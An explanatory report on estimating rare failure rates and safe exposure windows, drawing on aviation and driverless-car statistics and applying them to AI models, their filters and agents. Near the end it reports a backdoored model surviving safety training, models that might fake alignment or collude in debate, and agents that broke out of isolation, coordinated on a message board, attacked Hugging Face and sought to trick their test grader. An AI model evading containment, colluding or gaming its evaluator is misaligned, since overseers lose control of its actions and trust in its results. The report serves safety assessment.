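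Littlewood and Strigini argue that the lowest failure rate anyone can credibly claim depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. A program of a few lines in a nuclear protection system may allow far stronger claims than a large air traffic control network. Others have cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per use, but Littlewood and Strigini reject that reading. If the evidence can't support the target, they suggest that the authorities may openly accept a less strict one, at least at first, and treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk. That seems better than keeping the strict target and overstating the evidence to meet it.

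### Driverless miles

Driverless cars pose the same problem. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. That would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same fleet 400 years. By comparison, Google's cars drove themselves 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

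Crashes are far more common than deaths. Americans report 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would support a claim that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. Bishop (2016) argued that crashes might be the better measure in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a response on a mailing list for safety engineers. Seat belts and airbags will prevent deaths in most crashes, whoever is driving.

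That assumes a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's. If the cars crashed half as often but each crash was three times as likely to kill, they would cause 50 percent more deaths than human drivers while looking twice as safe by crash count. The same problem arises if an AI developer counts mild rule-breaking because serious harm is too rare to count. The count is useful only to the extent that mild and serious failures have the same causes and occur in a steady ratio.

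Researchers can now compare how often driverless cars and people crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, covers the evidence in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. US companies must report crashes of automated cars, but they don't have to report how many miles the cars drove or whether a person was driving. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. If a company doesn't publish this mileage, the public can count its crashes but can't tell whether they are frequent.

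Researchers can show that a driverless fleet crashes less often than human drivers long before they can show that it kills less often. Even 100 million driverless miles without a death would give an upper bound of three deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. In December 2025, a researcher who had revisited the RAND problem complained in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that people were still claiming great safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

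### Adding what was known before the test

The RAND calculation assumes we know nothing about a car except its mileage. In practice, engineers design and check a car's safety systems before it goes on the road, and that work should count as evidence about its failure rate. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence as a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate was before the test. But an engineer may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 80 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000", and not a whole curve of probabilities. If the engineer picks a curve for convenience, its shape may largely determine the answer when the test contains few failures or none.

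Strigini, Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The engineer states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion among all the priors consistent with that. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to records that contain failures and applied it to driverless cars.

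Suppose a system has a target of p = 5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per use. Its designers aimed for a rate ten times lower, ε = 5 × 10⁻⁹, and evidence from design and verification gives them a confidence of θ = 80 percent that they achieved it. For a test without failures, the least favourable prior puts the whole 80 percent at ε, the worst rate that still meets the designers' aim, and the other 20 percent just above p, where a system that misses the target is hardest to detect.

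A system at ε survives n uses with probability e^(−nε), and one at p with probability e^(−np). After n clean uses, the odds that the system meets the target are therefore at least

θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

The designers start with odds of 4 to 1 and need 19 to 1 for 95 percent confidence. The test therefore has to multiply the odds by 4.75, which takes n = ln 4.75 ÷ (4.5 × 10⁻⁸), or about 35 million uses without a failure.

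| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ | Clean uses needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96 million |
| 50% | 65 million |
| 80% | 35 million |
| 90% | 17 million |
| 95% | None |

Strong earlier evidence can reduce the number of trials needed by tens of millions, but a short test adds almost nothing to that evidence. A million uses without a failure would raise the designers' confidence only from 80 to 80.7 percent, so anyone who reports high confidence after such a test had most of it beforehand.

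A single failure can greatly reduce confidence that the system meets its target. Suppose one of the 35 million uses fails, and the designers think the failure rate could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰ but no lower. The least favourable prior now places the good systems at 10⁻¹⁰, where a failure in 35 million uses would be very surprising, and confidence drops to about 4 percent. If the designers had evidence that a good system would fail at a rate close to 5 × 10⁻⁹, confidence would be 66 percent. The conclusion can therefore depend on a detail of the prior that the designers may never have considered.

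The method still needs a justified value for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to have no safety faults after long use. They also point to simple safety mechanisms, such as a monitor that stops a car, which engineers may be able to verify by conventional means even if the main driving software relies on machine learning. For a new AI model, there may be no history of similar models with measured failure rates. Its developers also can't use the same tests both to set θ and as part of n.

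The calculation assumes that every use has the same chance of failure, that uses are independent, and that the system doesn't change. According to an earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the method doesn't solve every problem with the most extreme targets, which would need very strong prior beliefs. The method is more useful for modest targets, where a good design argument and a feasible test can each supply part of the confidence.

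### What counts as a failure

All these formulas start from a number of failures, and somebody has to decide what to include. For helicopter engines, CASA counts a sudden power loss if the engine loses more than 30 percent of its take-off power without giving the pilot enough warning to act. Its circular then gives an example of an accepted method for weighting each event by its cause:

| What investigators know about the event | Counts as |
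|---|---|
| The engine, its installation or correctly performed maintenance caused it | 1 |
| Investigators examined the engine but could not find a presumed cause | 0.5 |
| The cause is unknown, or nobody investigated the engine | 0 |
| Somebody used or maintained the helicopter or engine improperly | 0 |

Manufacturers may also reduce an event's weight if they have since made a mandatory repair that should prevent it from happening again.

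Suppose a type of engine has run for 2 million hours and suddenly lost power 30 times. Investigators blamed the engine for 10 events and improper use for 4, found no cause for 8, and did not examine the other 8. The method counts 10 + 8 × 0.5 = 14 failures, or 0.7 per 100,000 hours, which gives a twin-engined helicopter an exposure window of about 13 seconds.

Other rules would give different windows for the same 30 events. The engine caused 10 of the 14 events with a known cause. If that proportion also holds for the 16 unexplained events, the engine caused about 11 of them.

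| How to count the 30 events | Failures | Per 100,000 hours | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASA's example, less 3 failures for a repair | 11 | 0.55 | 16 seconds |
| CASA's example | 14 | 0.70 | 13 seconds |
| Unexplained events divided like explained ones | 21.4 | 1.07 | 8 seconds |
| Every event | 30 | 1.50 | 6 seconds |

The longest window is nearly three times as long as the shortest. In the last two rows, the engine's failure rate also exceeds the usual limit of one per 100,000 hours, so the operator might not get approval at all.

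Counting an uninvestigated event as zero treats missing information as evidence that the engine did not fail. It also gives the manufacturer a reason not to investigate, because an examination that finds nothing adds half a failure to the record, while an engine that the customer never sends back adds none. Some events can arguably be left out, since a failure caused by misuse is weak evidence about engines that are used carefully, and some reports of power loss may be wrong.

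AI developers face similar choices. Suppose a model has answered 10 million requests, and reviewers check a random 100,000 of the answers and find no failures. Only the checked answers are evidence, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵, which allows for up to 300 unnoticed failures in the 10 million answers. Reporting "no failures in 10 million" would give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is 100 times too low. The developer also has to decide how to count answers that reviewers found suspicious but couldn't classify. Counting them as zero failures would repeat the most doubtful part of the helicopter method.

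Which requests are counted matters as much. If one request in 1,000 concerns something dangerous, then 60 million requests without a failure include only 60,000 that test the model's behaviour on dangerous requests. The bound is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per request but 5 × 10⁻⁵ per dangerous request, and the second figure applies if most of the requests in the exposure window may be dangerous.

For a window without a misuse filter, the developer also needs to know how the model would have answered the requests that the filter blocked. An incident log from normal operation leaves these out because they did no harm. Engineers who assess driverless cars have a similar difficulty when a safety monitor applies the brakes, since a safe outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026)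 describes how researchers use recorded data and simulation to reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention. An AI developer could similarly give the blocked requests to the unfiltered model in a closed test and count the harmful answers.

Logs may also combine different kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad use an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor couldn't tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even an assessor who tries to be cautious may draw a dangerously optimistic conclusion from such a log. The developer of a misuse filter should therefore record the harmless requests the filter blocked separately from the harmful ones it let through.

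Developers may also want to discount a failure once they have fixed it, as engine manufacturers do after a repair. But if an engineer blocks only the exact wording that made a model misbehave, a slightly different wording may still cause the same misbehavior. The developer could test many variations before and after the fix and discount the failure only by the measured improvement. If the fix stops 60 of 100 variations that used to cause the misbehavior, the original failure should still count as 0.4 of a failure.

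## Count the exposure of an AI system

A helicopter that flies for an hour adds one hour to its exposure. An AI model can run as thousands of copies at once, so in one hour it may handle a few dozen requests or tens of millions. A developer that promises to switch off a misuse filter "for only an hour" has therefore said very little about the risk.

Suppose a model fails once in a billion requests (10⁻⁹ per request), and the public sends it a billion requests a day. The expected number of failures is one a day, and the chance of at least one in a day is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent. To meet the helicopter target of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the service could answer only 50 requests without the safeguard, which would take about four thousandths of a second. An office that sends the same model 1,000 requests a day would take 72 minutes to reach 50. Even with EASA's fleet limit of 10 percent, the public service could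 run without the safeguard for only 2.4 hours.

### Choose what to count

Requests are a convenient unit of exposure for a chatbot because the service normally logs them. Conversations may be a better unit if an early message affects the later answers. A model that has given one harmful answer may give five more in the same conversation, and those six answers are closer to one failure than to six separate failures.

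Counting requests works less well for agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A single agent run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The runs are also getting longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, that the model Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

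Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents 24 hours a day, and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Together the agents run for 720,000 agent-hours a day, so the company should expect 0.72 failures a day, with a 51 percent chance of at least one. If each task lasts 16 hours and each agent takes 200 actions an hour, the company could describe the same risk in four ways.

| Unit | Units per day | Failures per unit |
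|---|---|---|
| Action | 144 million | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Agent-hour | 720,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Task | 45,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Day, for all the agents together | 1 | 0.72 |

If the company borrowed 5 × 10⁻⁸ as its target without specifying a unit, the agents would pass when counted by action, with a failure rate a tenth of the target, but fail when counted by task, with a rate 320 times the target. The company can avoid this by setting the target for all its agents combined over the whole window. Any unit then gives the same answer, as long as the rate and the count both use it.

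The choice of unit matters again when the work changes. Suppose a company's agents complete 3 million ten-minute tasks without a failure, which supports an upper bound of 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate per task. The company then gives them 16-hour tasks. Each new task contains 96 times as much work, so if failures depend on time worked, the bound should be about 10⁻⁴ per task. If the company kept the old per-task bound, it would understate the possible risk about a hundredfold, a mistake it could avoid by counting agent-hours.

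Wider permissions can also increase exposure without adding agent-hours. Suppose two of an agent's 200 hourly actions can affect outside systems, for instance by sending an email or altering a live database. If the company widens the agent's permissions and that number rises from two to 20, the opportunities for harm rise tenfold over the same number of agent-hours. For this kind of harm, the company should count the actions that can affect outside systems.

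### Forecast the riskiest requests

A developer can measure fairly common failures by counting them in realistic traffic. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has a new model write a replacement. In tests covering about 1.3 million conversations, the estimates of unwanted behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, although the largest errors were around tenfold. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would happen almost 5,000 times a day.

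For rarer failures, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour being studied. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries would almost always pass a single test, but it has a higher elicitation probability, and is therefore more dangerous, than a query that does so once in a billion.

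If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and the model answers each of them once, then

chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When each query has a small probability of failure, the probability of at least one failure is close to the sum of those probabilities. A few queries may contribute most of it. If 999,999 queries each have a probability of 10⁻⁹ and one has a probability of 0.01, that one query accounts for about 90 percent of the risk, and a test on 1,000 of the million queries would probably miss it.

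Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the largest elicitation probability among n queries. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives three possible shapes for how such maxima behave. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls in a straight line at the high end:

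log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one query in n reaches. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a larger n and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁵, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 5 to 4, or by a fifth. The straight line implies that it will shrink by another fifth each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

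| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 0.009 | Forecast |
| 1 billion | 0.09 | Forecast |

If the model answered each of the 1,000 test queries once, the developer would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But even if we count each query at the lowest probability for its row, the table implies at least 0.27 harmful answers per million requests, or 270 a day at a billion requests a day.

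### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, with 100,000 machine-written queries about each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both from before safety training.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72 percent and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer can't tell in advance whether its own forecast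 will be within a factor of ten or far off.

The direction of an error also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes the window too long. The method underestimated the largest probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. When Jones and colleagues instead forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 queries, the average error was a factor of about 20 (1.3 orders of magnitude).

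Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because that can be calculated without sampling thousands of answers. However, a model could give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and looked for the keyword anywhere in the text. Its forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they covered at most 10,000 queries.

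The researchers also asked whether a model would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere under any of 100,000 different sets of instructions. These forecasts had small errors too. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a model that picks the safe option may act differently when it has real tools.

The deployments in these tests were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluations. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But a billion queries is six orders of magnitude more than 1,000, so half of that distance would be outside the range they tested. A small error in the slope also causes a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended. If the one-in-100 probability in the invented example had been 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵, the forecast for one query in a billion would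 have been 0.01 instead of 0.09.

The method also assumes that the test and the deployment draw their queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why the forecast may be wrong even when they do. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. The line then describes only ordinary prompts, so the forecast can be far too low.

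Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 60, although the deployment was only eight times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues had more often seen overestimates. A likely reason for the difference is that they generated all their queries on a subject from a single set of instructions, while real users write in more varied ways.

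An offensive first word is a mild failure, and the largest model in that experiment had 32 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to dangerous answers from the strongest models. It is still a reason to add a safety margin to the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this training reduced the squared error by a factor of about three and barely changed the models otherwise.

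### Measure rare answers with fewer samples

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with importance sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer:

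weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered copy

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers sampled. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the altered copy are harmful, and each was 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/5,000, and the estimate is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, if the researchers sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones.

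The altered copy must be able to give every harmful answer the original might give, or the estimate will leave some out. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few answers with very large weights could dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues blend the copy with the original and choose the blend that should give the steadiest estimates.

The researchers compared importance sampling with direct sampling of 10,000 answers per query on five small, openly available models. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison is weak for the rarest failures, because 10,000 direct samples will usually not include a one-in-a-million failure, and the researchers left out queries where direct sampling found no failures.

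Their direct samples also show how much testing one answer per request can understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74 percent of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. A developer should therefore count every regenerated answer as exposure, even if the user typed the question only once.

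Small changes in wording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose about 300 million times, from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. A developer that tested only the first wording would have had no useful estimate for the second.

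They then tested whether some queries could predict the risk from others. They split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, with 30 percent for evaluation and 70 percent for a simulated deployment. If F is the fraction of evaluation queries whose harm probability is at or below some threshold, then

chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold = 1 − Fⁿ

With F at 0.999, for example, 1,000 new queries have a 63 percent chance of including at least one above the threshold. The predictions matched the simulated deployment well, but the test was fairly easy. Almost every request in the deployment set also appeared, worded differently, in the evaluation set, and the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set. If no evaluation query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the formula predicts zero risk for any number of new queries. A developer would then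 need to extrapolate beyond the highest value in the test, using something like the line that Jones and colleagues use.

### Turn a forecast into a window

Importance sampling can supply the elicitation probabilities, and the line can extend them to more requests. In the invented example, the rate was at least 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ harmful answers per request. If the developer accepts a 10 percent chance of one harmful answer, the window is at most about 370,000 requests. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of this kind of risk were typically off by a factor of 20, and dividing the window by 20 to allow for that error leaves about 18,500 requests. The public service with a billion requests a day would reach that limit in 1.6 seconds, while a company tool with 10,000 requests a day could run for nearly two days.

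Without the forecast, the developer would have only a test of 1,000 answers with no failures. The rule of three would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.003 per request and the window at about 35 requests. The forecast allows a window 500 times as long, but this depends on the line being straight and on the test queries resembling those in the window. The second assumption can fail when people deliberately search for failures or when ordinary users find new uses for the model.

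*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) found that estimates of the probability of severe failures varied substantially with the source of the prompts. The paper treats each estimate as specific to both the model and the chosen prompts, and warns against reading it as the rate in real use. A developer should therefore record which prompts its failure rate came from and compare them with the requests it expects during the exposure window.

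Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast while the model is in use, to estimate how much longer it can run at low risk. In the invented example, the first query with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 should appear after about 19,000 requests. If one appeared after 2,000, the developer would have reason to close the window early. But the public service receives 19,000 requests in less than two seconds, so a person reading a dashboard would be too slow to respond.

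More research is needed on agents, because Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models without tools, and Jones and colleagues tested no long tasks. OpenAI has replayed 120,000 agent runs by its own employees, with another model imitating the responses of outside tools. Such replays can measure how often the more common failures happen, but supporting a claimed rate of 10⁻⁶ failures per agent-hour would take 3 million agent-hours without a failure. The 30,000 agents in the earlier example would run for that many hours in just over four days, and at that rate they would have three failures on average.

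## Check whether failures can happen together

Multiplying agent-hours by a failure rate gives the same expected number of failures whether they happen one at a time or all at once. But whether they happen together can matter more than the expected number. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several components, copies or safeguards fail together.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing during an exposure window, so the expected number of failures is one. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent, but the chance of ten or more is only about one in 9 million. If the copies can only fail all together, from a single cause, the chance of any failure drops to one in 1,000, but a failure then affects all 1,000 copies.

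A target that limits only the chance of any failure is easier to meet with linked copies than with independent ones. EASA's fleet limit allows a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the fleet. The independent copies would exceed that limit, while the linked copies' chance of failure would be a hundredth of it, even though they could do 1,000 times as much damage at once. A developer that runs many copies therefore also needs to limit the chance that more than a certain number fail together.

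Shared causes also weaken the evidence from running many copies. After 100 hours without a failure, the 30,000 agents in the earlier example would support a bound of 10⁻⁶ per agent-hour, but only for failures that affect one agent at a time. A faulty update, or an outage in a service that all the agents use, would have had only 100 hours to appear. For causes like these, the bound is 3/100 per hour, or one failure every 33 hours, and running more agents at once would not improve it. Extra copies do help with failures that depend on unusual requests, if the copies receive different requests.

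### Two engines over the ocean

A twin-engined airliner that loses an engine far from land has to divert to an airport on its remaining engine. The diversion is an exposure window because the aircraft has no backup engine, and regulators limit its length. US rules normally keep these aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) records that the agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean from 1977, then up to 120 minutes from 1985 and 180 minutes from 1988.

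Longer diversions required more reliable engines. The FAA looked for about 0.05 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for 120-minute diversions and set a target of 0.02 for 180-minute diversions. *CAAP 21 ETOPS*, guidance from the United Arab Emirates' regulator, the GCAA, allows diversion time to vary continuously with engine reliability.

Suppose a flight lasts T = 10 hours, a diversion always takes D = 3 hours, and each engine fails at a rate of λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour. The probability that one of the two engines fails is 2λT, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. The probability that the other then fails during the diversion is λD, or 3 × 10⁻⁵. The chance of losing both is the product, 6 × 10⁻⁹, or about one flight in 170 million.

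That product is correct only if the engines fail independently. The beta-factor model is a simple way to drop this assumption. It attributes a fraction β of each engine's failures to causes that stop both engines at once. Both engines then fail together at a rate of βλ, and each fails alone at a rate of (1 − β)λ. Hence:

chance of losing both engines ≈ βλT + 2(1 − β)λ²TD

If 1 percent of failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ × 10 = 10⁻⁶. The second is still about 6 × 10⁻⁹, so the total risk is nearly 170 times what the independent calculation gave.

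| Failures with a shared cause | Chance of losing both engines, 3-hour diversion | Same, 1-hour diversion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.01% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.06 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.006 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.002 × 10⁻⁶ |

If engine failures never share a cause, cutting the diversion from three hours to one removes two thirds of the risk. If 1 percent of engine failures have a shared cause, the same cut removes less than half a percent, because a shared cause stops both engines at once, however close the airport is. Shared causes make up the larger part of the risk once β, the fraction of engine failures they account for, exceeds about 2λD, which is 6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one failure in 17,000.

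By 2004, airlines were making more than 1,000 of these extended twin-engine flights a day. If every flight matched the example, a flight would lose both engines about once every 460 years with no shared causes, and once every 2.7 years if 1 percent of engine failures had a shared cause.

Flight records alone can hardly show that β is small enough. By the rule of three, even a claim that β is below 1 percent would need about 300 engine failures, none of them shared. At the rate in the example, it would take 30 million engine hours to see that many failures. The FAA's older guidance asked for at least 250,000 engine hours before approval, in which an engine meeting the 180-minute target would have about five shutdowns. The FAA therefore also examined what had caused the shutdowns and had the manufacturer list corrections. It required at least three independent electrical generators, and it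 still monitors the worldwide fleet's shutdown rate after approval.

### Three engines and one missing part

On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, describes what followed in *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*. At 9:15, a light warned of low oil pressure in one engine, and the crew shut it down and turned back. The second engine stopped at 9:28 and the third at 9:33. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the first engine. They landed at 9:46, and nobody was hurt.

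If engines failed independently at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance of losing all three in the same hour would be 10⁻¹⁵. But an inspection meant to prevent engine failures had given all three engines the same fault. Mechanics periodically remove a magnetic plug called the master chip detector to look for metal particles, an early sign of engine trouble. They had left the O-ring seals off the detectors on all three engines, and the oil leaked out. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* blames the mechanics for not following the installation procedure, and also their supervisors and the airline's management.

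The airline had already had warnings. The NTSB found 12 earlier incidents of oil loss on the same type of engine between September 1981 and May 1983. Eight of them forced the shutdown of one engine, and chip detectors without seals caused three of those shutdowns. Someone who only counted these three single-engine failures to calculate a failure rate, without looking at their cause, would have missed that a mechanic could make the same mistake on every engine in one night.

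The engines on Flight 855 stopped over 18 minutes, whereas the beta-factor model assumes a shared cause stops them all at once. When a shared cause acts slowly, a nearby airport still helps, because the plane may reach it before the last engine stops. The model may therefore overstate the risk of a short diversion. Engineers should ask how quickly each likely cause would act.

The US Code of Federal Regulations now restricts "dual maintenance" on long-range twin-engine aircraft. An airline may not work on two identical or very similar critical systems during the same maintenance visit if poor work could make them fail. The rule has an exception, for which the FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations*, a correction to the original wording, requires somebody to test the work on the ground, and also in flight if the airline's maintenance programme calls for it.

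However, the FAA excused aircraft with more than two engines from the special maintenance requirements because it accepted that their engines were reliable enough and that they had enough spares. That reasoning works for separate failures, but Flight 855 also had a spare engine. Under the beta-factor model, a third engine does not reduce βλT if the shared cause stops all three.

### Filters with the same blind spot

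An AI developer may rely on several filters to catch harmful requests. If three filters each miss 1 percent of them, and the misses are independent, all three miss one harmful request in a million. If the filters share a blind spot that covers 0.5 percent of harmful requests, all three miss one in 200, which is 5,000 times as many. Adding a fourth filter with the same blind spot would barely reduce that number.

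If the developer assumes nothing about how the misses overlap, it can claim only that the three filters together miss at most 1 percent of harmful requests, which is the miss rate of the best filter alone. Suppose a service must rely on these filters for a while without its human reviewers. It receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, and the developer will accept a one in ten chance that any request gets past all three during that time.

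| Assumption about the three filters | Harmful requests missed by all three | Longest window |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1 in 1 million | About 100 days |
| Shared blind spot on 0.5% | 1 in 200 | About 30 minutes |
| No assumption | Up to 1 in 100 | About 15 minutes |

The developer can check for overlap by running all the filters on the same harmful requests and counting joint misses. In a test of 10,000 requests, independent filters should produce a joint miss about once in 100 tests, while filters with the shared blind spot should produce about 50 per test. Zero joint misses would rule out that blind spot but would only support an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the joint miss rate. The developer would need 3 million harmful requests with no joint miss to support a bound of one in a million directly, and those requests would have to resemble the real ones.

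A shared blind spot can also make it look safe to switch a filter off. With independent filters, dropping from three to two raises the joint miss rate a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000. The blind spot shrinks that increase, and the rate goes only from 0.5 percent to about 0.503 percent. A developer that saw no increase in harm during an hour without the third filter might conclude that the remaining two provided plenty of protection, when the third had been adding almost none.

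Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked how far alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI models behave as people intend, share this problem of correlated failure. They compared seven techniques with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail.

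Three of the cheapest alignment techniques share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI model, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities. They could all fail if the model learned early on to fake good behaviour, if later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, made it misbehave more widely, or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it.

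Dung and Mai find more promise in two techniques with different weaknesses. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. This may expose a deceptive model, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering changes the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't affect it, though a model that had already learned to deceive might evade it. Both techniques can still fail if the model applies its training in dangerous ways to new situations, a weakness they find in six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in a leading language model.

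This comparison is theoretical and can't give a value for β, since two techniques that deception could defeat might still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai do cite one experiment in which several safeguards failed together. Researchers gave a model a backdoor that made it misbehave only when its prompt contained a particular trigger, and three standard kinds of safety training combined did not remove it.

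They argue that a less reliable technique may be worth more than a better one if it fails on different occasions. If a developer's existing filter misses 1 percent of harmful requests, adding a second filter that also misses 1 percent, half of them the same requests, lowers the joint miss rate to about 0.5 percent. Adding a much weaker filter that misses 10 percent, independently of the first, lowers it to 0.1 percent.

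### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit specified weaknesses in software. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full abilities. Instead, it relied on isolating each agent in its own environment, cut off from the internet and other agents.

The isolation failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for clues about how to trick the program they thought would score their tests.

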